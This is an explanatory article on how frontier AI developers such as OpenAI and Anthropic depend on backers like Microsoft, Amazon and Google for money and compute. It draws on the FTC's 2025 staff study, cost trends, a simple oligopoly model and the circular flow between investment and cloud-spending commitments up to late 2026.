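# Generative AI startups and their dependence on the technology companies that back them

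## How startups came to build frontier models

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Two of its best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, come from the startups OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Both companies are model developers, meaning they train their own large generative models, and both work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both got there with outside help. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. These three companies are backers, meaning investors that also supply a developer with computing, chips or customers. They also develop models that compete with those of the companies they fund.

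### What making and running a model involves

A generative model learns the patterns in a large body of examples and produces new material with the same patterns. The fullest public account of how the industry around these models is organized is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

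Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of content through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts what comes next in a text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, and FTC staff calculated that this is equivalent to roughly 112 million novels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer shapes the model's behavior with smaller and more carefully chosen data. People often rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they prefer.

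Developers must pay the large cost of training a model before they have anything to sell. Once the model is in service, answering each request takes further computation, called inference, and that cost grows with the number of users. Both training and inference require processing power, which the industry calls compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study wrote that the quality of results was now "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". That company sells computing and so benefits from this view, but Amodei, whose company buys computing, was planning on the same assumption.

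Developers also choose how to release their models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. When the FTC staff wrote their report, all the companies they studied had closed flagship models.

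### The layers of the industry

The FTC staff describe four layers, each of which depends on the one beneath it.

The bottom layer consists of accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most familiar. Nvidia designs them and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make them. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, ties developers to its chips because it works only with Nvidia hardware. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers used CUDA. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators, but at the time of the study they did not sell them, and developers had to rent them through the designer's own cloud.

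Cloud providers rent developers computing power from chips in their data centers. AI requires fast networks between thousands of these chips, as well as cooling, land and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can pay for this. In the second quarter of 2024 alone, Microsoft had $19 billion in capital spending and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $13 billion, most of it for data centers and servers. In 2023, some AI developers reportedly waited months for servers with the right chips.

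Models are the third layer and applications are the fourth. An application may be a chatbot with a monthly subscription or a feature inside an existing product, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. Many businesses that want a model in their own software get it from a cloud marketplace, where a cloud provider offers models from several developers. DoorDash, a delivery company, built a telephone assistant on Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock, so its account is with Amazon.

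The table shows which layers the five companies in the FTC study occupied with products of their own in January 2025.

| Company | Accelerators | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | AI summaries in search |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Shopping assistant |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Phi | Copilot |
| OpenAI | None | None | GPT | ChatGPT |
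| Anthropic | None | None | Claude | Claude chatbot |

### From Google's laboratories to the startups

Much of the underlying research was done at Google. In 2014 the company bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, reportedly for more than $500 million. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design that most large language models now use. All eight authors did the work at Google.

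Earlier language systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A Transformer instead uses attention, which calculates how much weight each position in a text should give to every other position, and it does this for all positions at once. The number of sequential steps in an attention layer therefore stays constant as the text gets longer, whereas in a recurrent network it grows. Accelerators are very well suited to this kind of parallel computation. Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation. Their larger model beat the best earlier systems on a standard English-to-German test by more than two points on BLEU, a score that compares machine translations with human ones, and set a new single-model record for English to French. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia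 GPUs.

Google had published the design, and a small group could afford to try it. Seven years later, Amodei was talking about models that cost a billion dollars each. The knowledge had spread easily, but by then only a few companies could provide the computing needed to stay at the frontier.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI for the common good, according to the Associated Press' *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026). In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" structure, which let it take outside investment while limiting investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. As part of the deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, which it ranked among the five most powerful publicly known. The two companies have since changed their contract more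 than once.

Microsoft's money may also have helped to create OpenAI's main rival. Amodei, then OpenAI's head of research, left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic. In *Anthropic*, a profile from the investment firm Contrary, Guo, Ao and colleagues link the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the 2019 investment. They also quote Amodei's own account, which is different but compatible. He describes a group who believed that models would keep improving almost without end as developers put more compute into them, and that scale alone would not give them good values. If more compute was the way to improve models, a new company with no data centers would need to use another company's, and Anthropic eventually took money and computing from both Amazon and Google.

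Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, itself a startup, although Dario Amodei had earlier worked at Google. Founders of other startups came more directly from the large technology companies. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, had eight authors, all of whom eventually left Google. One of them, Aidan Gomez, who was a 20-year-old intern there in 2017, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Another, Noam Shazeer, co-founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with a former DeepMind colleague and the investor Reid Hoffman. A researcher from DeepMind and two from Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023.

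OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity surprised even people in the field. Until then, large technology companies could treat language models as a research project. In 2023, the backers began to form or expand billion-dollar partnerships with developers, and Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, to form Google DeepMind.

### Three kinds of developer in late 2026

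Today's developers differ mostly in where their money and compute come from. Some are units of large firms, some are startups with a backer, and some are startups without one.

Google DeepMind is the strongest of the in-house units. In a Fortune commentary, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) points out that Google owns its chips, its cloud, its models and the products that deliver them, from search to smartphones. Other large companies have had less success with their own models. According to the same commentary, Meta's Llama has little weight in the market, and Microsoft and Amazon work heavily with other companies' models. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, fares no better than Llama. xAI began as an independent startup but now counts as an in-house unit because it has merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

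OpenAI and Anthropic are the startups with backers, though both are now large companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $107 billion from the offering and a private placement alongside it. Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. He also puts Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on language models through APIs at 55 percent. That figure needs some care because it comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and leaves out much of Google's business, which Google sells inside larger software and cloud packages.

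Observers name different leaders, partly because they ask different questions. Pejic looks at who can go on paying for larger models, and thinks the race has narrowed to Anthropic and Google because OpenAI's losses are much heavier and it cannot yet raise money on the stock market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article from the week before, names Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Parekh set out to compare those two companies and left Google aside. Anthropic and OpenAI began as startups, and the Transformer was invented at Google.

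Mistral comes closest to being a frontier startup without a backer, though even that label is debatable. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, which the company calls the largest equity round ever for a European technology firm. Samsung led the round, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had led the one before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, reads this as backing from industrial manufacturers in place of American venture capital, which fits Mistral's pitch that customers should control the infrastructure their AI runs on. But Mistral still has ties to suppliers, since Samsung makes chips and memory and Microsoft struck a partnership with Mistral in 2024. Mistral has also specialized, with a strong focus on open-weight models. *KI-Hoffnung Mistral sichert sich Rekordfinanzierung* (Technologist, 2026) still describes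 a wide gap in resources between Mistral and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's share sale raised roughly 30 times as much as Mistral's round. Inflection and Character.AI did not last as independent frontier developers, and both lost their leaders to large firms in 2024.

Frontier work moved only partly into startups. Google kept building frontier models, and the two startups that caught up with it each had a backer.

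### The investments on record, and the FTC study

According to public reports collected by FTC staff, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. These investments total $24.3 billion, but that includes money promised as well as money paid. Microsoft's securities filing describes $13 billion of its share as "total funding commitments", and most of Google's figure is an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion. These figures are now out of date. By Parekh's count, Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

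Press releases and newspaper reports gave these headline sums but few details of what each side owed the other. The FTC sought those details under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to demand information from companies without suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent compulsory orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It asked for the agreements and the reasoning behind them, their practical effects, including on product releases and oversight, and the companies' own analyses of competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the commissioners voted 5-0 in January 2025 to let the staff publish their report.

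The FTC staff study describes these contracts in more detail than any other public document, but to protect trade secrets, the staff merged or anonymized much of what they learned and blacked out many passages. In one quotation, a cloud provider's employee complains that a few large customers are hoarding scarce GPUs because of steep discounts, but the size of the discounts is missing. Many findings concern "at least one partnership", so readers cannot tell whether the term bound OpenAI or Anthropic. The study is therefore good evidence that a given term existed in 2024, but weaker evidence about who had agreed to it. It also provides little information about smaller developers, since the FTC chose these partnerships because they were the largest.

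The staff describe their work as neither a legal nor an economic analysis and take no position on whether anyone broke the law. Two of the five commissioners wanted the staff to say even less. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which his colleague Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publication and praised the account of the industry's layers. He objected to the chapter on possible effects on competition, which he called speculation from a quick and narrow study, and he advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection does not apply to the description of the contracts. The bigger problem with that description is its age, because the companies' documents stop before Amazon's second $4 billion investment in Anthropic, in November 2024, and before Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement.

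## Why a frontier developer needs a large backer

A frontier developer must pay for training before it has a model to sell, and for inference afterwards. It must also order the machines for both jobs years before it knows how many customers it will have. Few software startups face such costs on a similar scale.

### Training, use and capacity

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) divides a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a much smaller one for each version fine-tuned for a particular purpose, and a low variable cost for each answer. The pretraining cost covers compute, data and specialist staff, and is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.

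This fixed cost has risen quickly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated it for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Each estimate added the value the chips lost while the developer was using them to the cost of the electricity. These costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. With staff costs included, chips and salaries were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

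*Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a newer and higher figure for the growth in training costs, 3.5 times a year. Two other trends on the same page roughly account for it. The compute in a frontier training run has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

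Dollar figures for individual models are harder to find. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024 revision) cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023. Three years of growth at 3.5 times a year would raise that to about $5.6 billion, near the low end of Dario Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026. At 2.4 times a year, the figure would be only $1.8 billion. Both results are extrapolations, and the gap between them gives some idea of how little outsiders know about what a current model costs. Korinek and Vipra also point out that such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

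A developer's total spending on compute is easier to establish. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Part of this money goes to answering customers. A conventional software company can serve one more user for almost nothing. For a model provider, ten times as much use costs roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A heavy user on a flat $20 subscription can use more than $20 worth of compute, so these plans tend to have usage limits. Chips and software keep getting more efficient, but usage has grown faster, so total spending has kept climbing, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, raise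 spending further. They process far more tokens per task than a chatbot does, according to the OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026).

Training and running AI models both require data centers, which are slow to build. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build and costs $38 billion up front. Developers therefore have to guess at demand well in advance. Anthropic, for example, has already agreed to buy capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to its prospectus (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

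Anthropic's customers have mostly promised much less in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic pays for idle machines if it orders too much capacity, and must turn customers away or find more at short notice if it orders too little. In 2026 it had to pay a high price for capacity it found at short notice.

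### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's stock market listing made it possible to compare a frontier developer's compute bill with its sales. The figures for the first half of each year come from the prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and the research firm Sacra.

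| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% |

Within a year, Anthropic went from spending twice its revenue on compute to spending a little more than half of it. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of the capacity it had ordered in advance. That cost was largely fixed, so it took up a smaller share of revenue as sales grew.

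Anthropic's compute spending then rose from about 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 percent in the third, partly reversing the improvement. Anthropic attributed the decline in its margin mainly to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, about half of the quarter's total. It said in its filing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, although Nolan notes that expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have stayed in profit.

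These ratios include compute for training and research as well as for serving customers, so they do not measure how much Anthropic earns on each answer. They still show that a frontier developer with enough customers can cover its compute bill from sales, at least for a time. In early 2025 Anthropic's sales did not cover that bill, and it needed outside money to pay the difference.

### Few producers or many?

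When a product has a large fixed cost and a low cost for each additional unit, its average cost falls as output grows. These economies of scale let the largest seller undercut its competitors. Vipra and Korinek argued in September 2023 that frontier models fit this description well. They also saw economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several products more cheaply than several companies can make one each. A single model needs only small changes to plan a holiday or find errors in code. Early entrants have further advantages because they have already secured scarce chips and staff and can learn from their users' conversations.

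Companies that train similar models pay for the same work twice, so total costs would be lowest with a single producer. Vipra and Korinek therefore thought the frontier tended toward natural monopoly. They expected one or a few companies to make the most capable models, with intense competition among companies making weaker models, which need fewer chips and less specialized staff.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, and products built on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI. But by November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra revised their paper, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. The top model was expected to beat the runner-up in only about 55 percent of comparisons. OpenAI had also cut the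 cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra described this as close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with interchangeable products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of producing one more unit.

The OECD brief reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. It also reports that the number of companies offering the best performance available at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, though companies rarely stayed in that group for more than a few months.

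No monopoly has emerged, and the prediction that a small group of developers would lead has held up better. A low-cost model can join the OECD's group of eight without performing nearly as well as the best model, and surpassing GPT-4 was much easier in late 2024 than when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier by compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Revenue is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The OECD found evidence of new entry but still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

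Vipra and Korinek seem to have been right about the two tiers, but they seem to have overestimated how safe the leader's position would be. They interpret xAI's rise as showing that the frontier is open to competition "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", which is a demanding condition for a startup.

### How fixed cost limits the number of firms

A simple model helps to explain why the frontier has room for several companies but not for dozens. In a Cournot market, firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. Their combined output, Q, sets the price, which is a − bQ. Each unit costs c to make. If there are n identical firms, each does best by producing (a − c) / b(n + 1) units, and before fixed costs it earns

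(a − c)² / b(n + 1)²

Let V stand for (a − c)² / b. V measures the size of the market, and it equals four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. Each firm then earns V / (n + 1)². It can survive only if this covers its fixed cost, F, so the market can support n firms as long as

(n + 1)² ≤ V / F

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the real market. Suppose that V is $400 billion and the fixed cost F is $4 billion. V / F is then 100, and nine firms survive, each earning exactly enough to cover its fixed cost. If F rises to $40 billion, V / F falls to 10 and only two firms survive. They earn about $44 billion each, but a third firm would reduce earnings to $25 billion each, below the $40 billion fixed cost. If V also grows tenfold, to $4 trillion, nine firms can survive again.

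Rising training costs therefore do not reduce the number of developers by themselves, because how many survive depends on whether demand keeps up. If a developer's whole fixed cost grew as fast as training costs, by a factor of 3.5 a year, demand (V) would have to grow just as fast to support the same number of firms.

Recent demand has probably grown fast enough to keep up with training costs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Its growth slowed to 47 percent over the quarter, but a year at that rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7. Some of this revenue may have come at the expense of rivals, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the market. Anthropic also expects its growth to slow. If demand slows before training costs do, some developers will drop out, according to the model.

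The model's assumption of Cournot competition favors the firms, because it lets them keep some profit on each unit. Under pure Bertrand competition, the price would fall to the cost of a unit, and even two firms could not recover their fixed costs. Competition in 2026 appears to fall between the two. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, but the company still reported a 15 percent operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charges.

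The model also assumes that firms know the size of the market before they pay to enter it. Frontier developers had to pay first, and for several years they had almost no sales from which to estimate the market's size.

### Why venture capital was not enough

OpenAI had no mass-market product when Microsoft first invested in it in 2019. Microsoft's returns were reportedly capped at 100 times its investment. The cap is unlikely to have deterred many investors because, as Vipra and Korinek note, even the top one percent of American venture funds return only about 29 times what their investors put in. The amount of money needed was a bigger obstacle, and so was the difficulty of using it to get working chips.

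The supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI reportedly cost $1.2 billion. In 2025, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. Mistral's €3 billion round would cover only about a tenth of the up-front cost of a gigawatt data center.

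Cash was also of limited use when chips were scarce, as they were in 2023, and venture funds had no data centers to offer. Vipra and Korinek observed that a close arrangement with a cloud provider helped a developer through such shortages, because the provider could reserve capacity for it.

A cloud provider could also justify an investment that looked too large or too risky to a venture fund, whose only return comes from its shares. If the startup succeeds, the provider gains a large customer for its computing and may get a model for its own products. If the startup fails, the provider loses its investment but can still rent the data center the startup used to someone else.

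The backer could also be someone other than a cloud provider. xAI had the backing of its founder, Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world.

### Financial investors and the stock market

By 2026, Anthropic could raise large sums from investors that had no computing to sell. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led its $65 billion funding round in May. Of this, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The other $50 billion was about twice what Microsoft, Amazon and Google had together invested in OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2025, based on FTC figures.

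At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it raised another $107 billion by selling shares in November. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, Sacra reports. It has promised to spend several times its reserves over the coming years, but it no longer needs a backer to pay its current bills.

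Developers can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a set of data centers that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo lend the largest part, $34.5 billion, to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the debt.

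If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from the spread of TPUs, must cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of this protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect. The lower rate saves $660 million a year in interest. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that saving, because the protected lenders are also first in line for repayment.

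Another $15.2 billion pays for the buildings. Fluidstack will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. This looks right for Anthropic. The deals are weaker evidence that a developer can manage without a backer, since suppliers' promises supported all but $4.5 billion of the debt. Google used its credit to support the borrowing, when it might previously have provided cash.

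Investors' money also does little to shorten the two years it takes to build a large data center. Anthropic is developing its own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to replace expensive short-term compute, but only as the new capacity comes into service. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) still describes compute as the industry's most significant bottleneck. Developers have some room to look beyond their backers for compute, however. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

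OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals only $40 billion a year. It has not yet listed its shares, so it must find private investors or lenders to cover the gap.

A new developer would find it even harder to raise enough money without a large backer. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026, and most of its money from financial investors came after that growth had begun. A company without a product has no revenue growth to show investors. It also faces much higher computing costs. In 2019, $1 billion was enough to make Microsoft OpenAI's main backer, but the same amount now pays for about nine days of Anthropic's compute.

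## Investment that returns as cloud spending

A new developer still needs a large backer, and the backer is usually also the company that sells it computing. When a cloud provider invests in a developer, the developer spends a large part of the investment on that provider's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending.

### How the loop works

The provider pays cash for shares in the developer, or for notes that can later turn into shares. At about the same time, the developer signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy a minimum amount of computing from the provider. As the developer trains and runs its models, it pays the provider for computing, and the provider records the payments as revenue, like any other cloud sale. If the developer later sells new shares at a higher price, the provider, which still holds its stake in the developer, can also record the increase in that stake's value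 as profit.

The sales in this loop are real, because the developer receives computing it would otherwise have had to buy elsewhere, and the provider has to build and run the machines. But the provider parts with less cash than the announced investment suggests. FTC staff describe the provider as "effectively investing in the partnership through the provision of cloud computing", and they note that providers may have wanted to limit their possible losses this way.

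In some early deals, the startup promised to spend about as much with its investor as the investor put in. According to public reports that the staff collected, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which matched Amazon's first investment. It promised Google at least $3 billion, more than the $2.55 billion that Google had invested or agreed to invest. The staff found no figure more precise than "billions" for OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft.

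Internal documents found by FTC staff suggest that several of the companies in the study saw investment and cloud spending as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. At least one company, however, had said publicly that its cloud contracts were separate from its investments and that different teams had decided on them.

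Amazon says publicly that its investment in Anthropic is separate from their commercial relationship, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Google and Amazon’s biggest profit driver last quarter was their Anthropic stakes*. The two may be formally separate, but some of Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends on milestones set in units of computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. And when Amazon told regulators about its investment in OpenAI, it described their new cloud contract as signed "in connection with" that investment.

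### What the stake costs the backer

A made-up example shows how much the loop can save a provider. Suppose that it invests $10 billion in a startup. The startup spends $8 billion of this on the provider's cloud and the rest on staff and other costs. Serving the startup costs the provider $4 billion in machines, buildings and power. Its net outlay is then

$10 billion − $8 billion + $4 billion = $6 billion

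The provider has spent $6 billion and holds shares priced at $10 billion, so it breaks even overall if the shares are eventually worth $6 billion. A venture fund that bought the same shares at the same price would lose 40 percent of its money at that value.

The provider records the $10 billion investment as an exchange of cash for shares, so it does not count as a cost. It records the cloud sales as revenue and therefore reports a $4 billion profit on them, even though its cash has fallen by $6 billion.

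The example assumes a generous profit margin. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). At that margin, serving $8 billion of sales would cost about $4.9 billion, and the net outlay would be $6.9 billion. Discounts would increase that outlay. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI machines for customers who committed to three years, and FTC staff found that some backers gave their partners discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones.

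A more important assumption in the calculation is that the provider would not have earned the $4 billion profit on cloud sales without the investment. If another customer would have bought the same computing at the same price, the provider gains nothing by selling to the startup instead, and the stake costs it the full $10 billion. Cloud sales to the startup reduce the cost of the stake only if the provider has spare capacity, or if it builds profitable capacity that it would not have built without the startup's commitment. In 2023, when customers were waiting months for chips, the discount was probably much smaller than it appears from the cash flows.

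The startup may also fail before it has used the computing capacity. One provider in the FTC study expected to recover its capital spending even in "the improbable case of default", because it could sell the capacity to others or use it internally.

To see how far that protects the provider, suppose that $3 billion of the $4 billion cost is for equipment bought at the start and the other $1 billion is for running it over the life of the contract. The startup fails after using a quarter of the computing. It has paid $2 billion, and the provider has spent $3.25 billion on equipment and running costs. Whether the provider makes a profit or a loss then depends on what other customers will pay for the remaining three quarters.

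| Outcome (billions of dollars) | Paid by the startup | Paid by others | Cost of computing | Net outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup completes its contract | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Startup fails, capacity sells at full price | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Startup fails, capacity sells at half price | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Startup fails, nobody wants the capacity | 2 | 0 | 3.25 | 11.25 |

If the startup fails and the provider can resell the startup's computing capacity at full price, it ends up with the same cash as if the startup had survived, but its shares in the startup are worthless. Resale protects only the money spent on the data center, so the provider's reasoning in the FTC documents was sound for the equipment as long as chips stayed scarce. But when chips are scarce, the loop also saves the provider little money.

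The table also assumes that the startup has spent all $10 billion by the time it fails. A backer can reduce that risk by paying in stages, as Amazon and Google now do.

### Recent terms

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the schedule. The first $15 billion was due on March 31, 2026. Amazon must invest the other $35 billion when OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever happens first, but it may invest sooner. The obligation ends if Amazon has not invested the money by December 31, 2028.

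OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS. Amazon announced that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and that AWS would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

The timing favors Amazon. OpenAI is more likely to meet its milestones or go public when its business is doing well, so most of Amazon's money may arrive when OpenAI needs it least. The companies announced no similar condition on OpenAI's cloud spending.

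Google has made a comparable arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion on top of its earlier investments, according to Roytburg. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* puts Amazon's commitment to Anthropic at up to $25 billion.

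Anthropic has promised much more in return, and its promises do not depend on how fast it grows. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". It also owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, about four years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Spread evenly, the Google contract costs about $17 billion a year and the Amazon contract $11 billion.

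In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft, according to VectorShift. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, as Game Industry Library (2026) reports from Microsoft's accounts.

The next table compares what each backer put in or promised with what the developer agreed to buy from it.

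| Backer and developer | Investment | Purchase commitment | Investment as a share of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, first deal | $4 billion | At least $4 billion | Up to 100% |
| Google and Anthropic, by January 2025 | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Up to 85% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | $13 billion | $250 billion | 5% |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $50 billion | $138 billion | 36% |
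| Amazon and Anthropic, November 2026 | $18 billion | At least $110 billion | Up to 16% |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2026 | $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion | Up to 27% |

The Anthropic figures for November 2026 cover money that Amazon and Google had already invested, including about $10 billion that Google paid for shares at the listing. Further payments under existing promises would raise the percentages, but Anthropic spent some of the older money before the current commitments began.

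In the first deals, a developer could meet all or nearly all of its spending commitment with the backer's own money, but the later commitments are too large for that. Even if Anthropic sent every dollar of Amazon's investment back to AWS, it would have to find more than $90 billion elsewhere. Most of the spending under the later contracts is therefore not "circular" in the way the early deals were. The developers are still no less dependent on their suppliers, because they now owe them several times what the suppliers invested, over periods of up to ten years.

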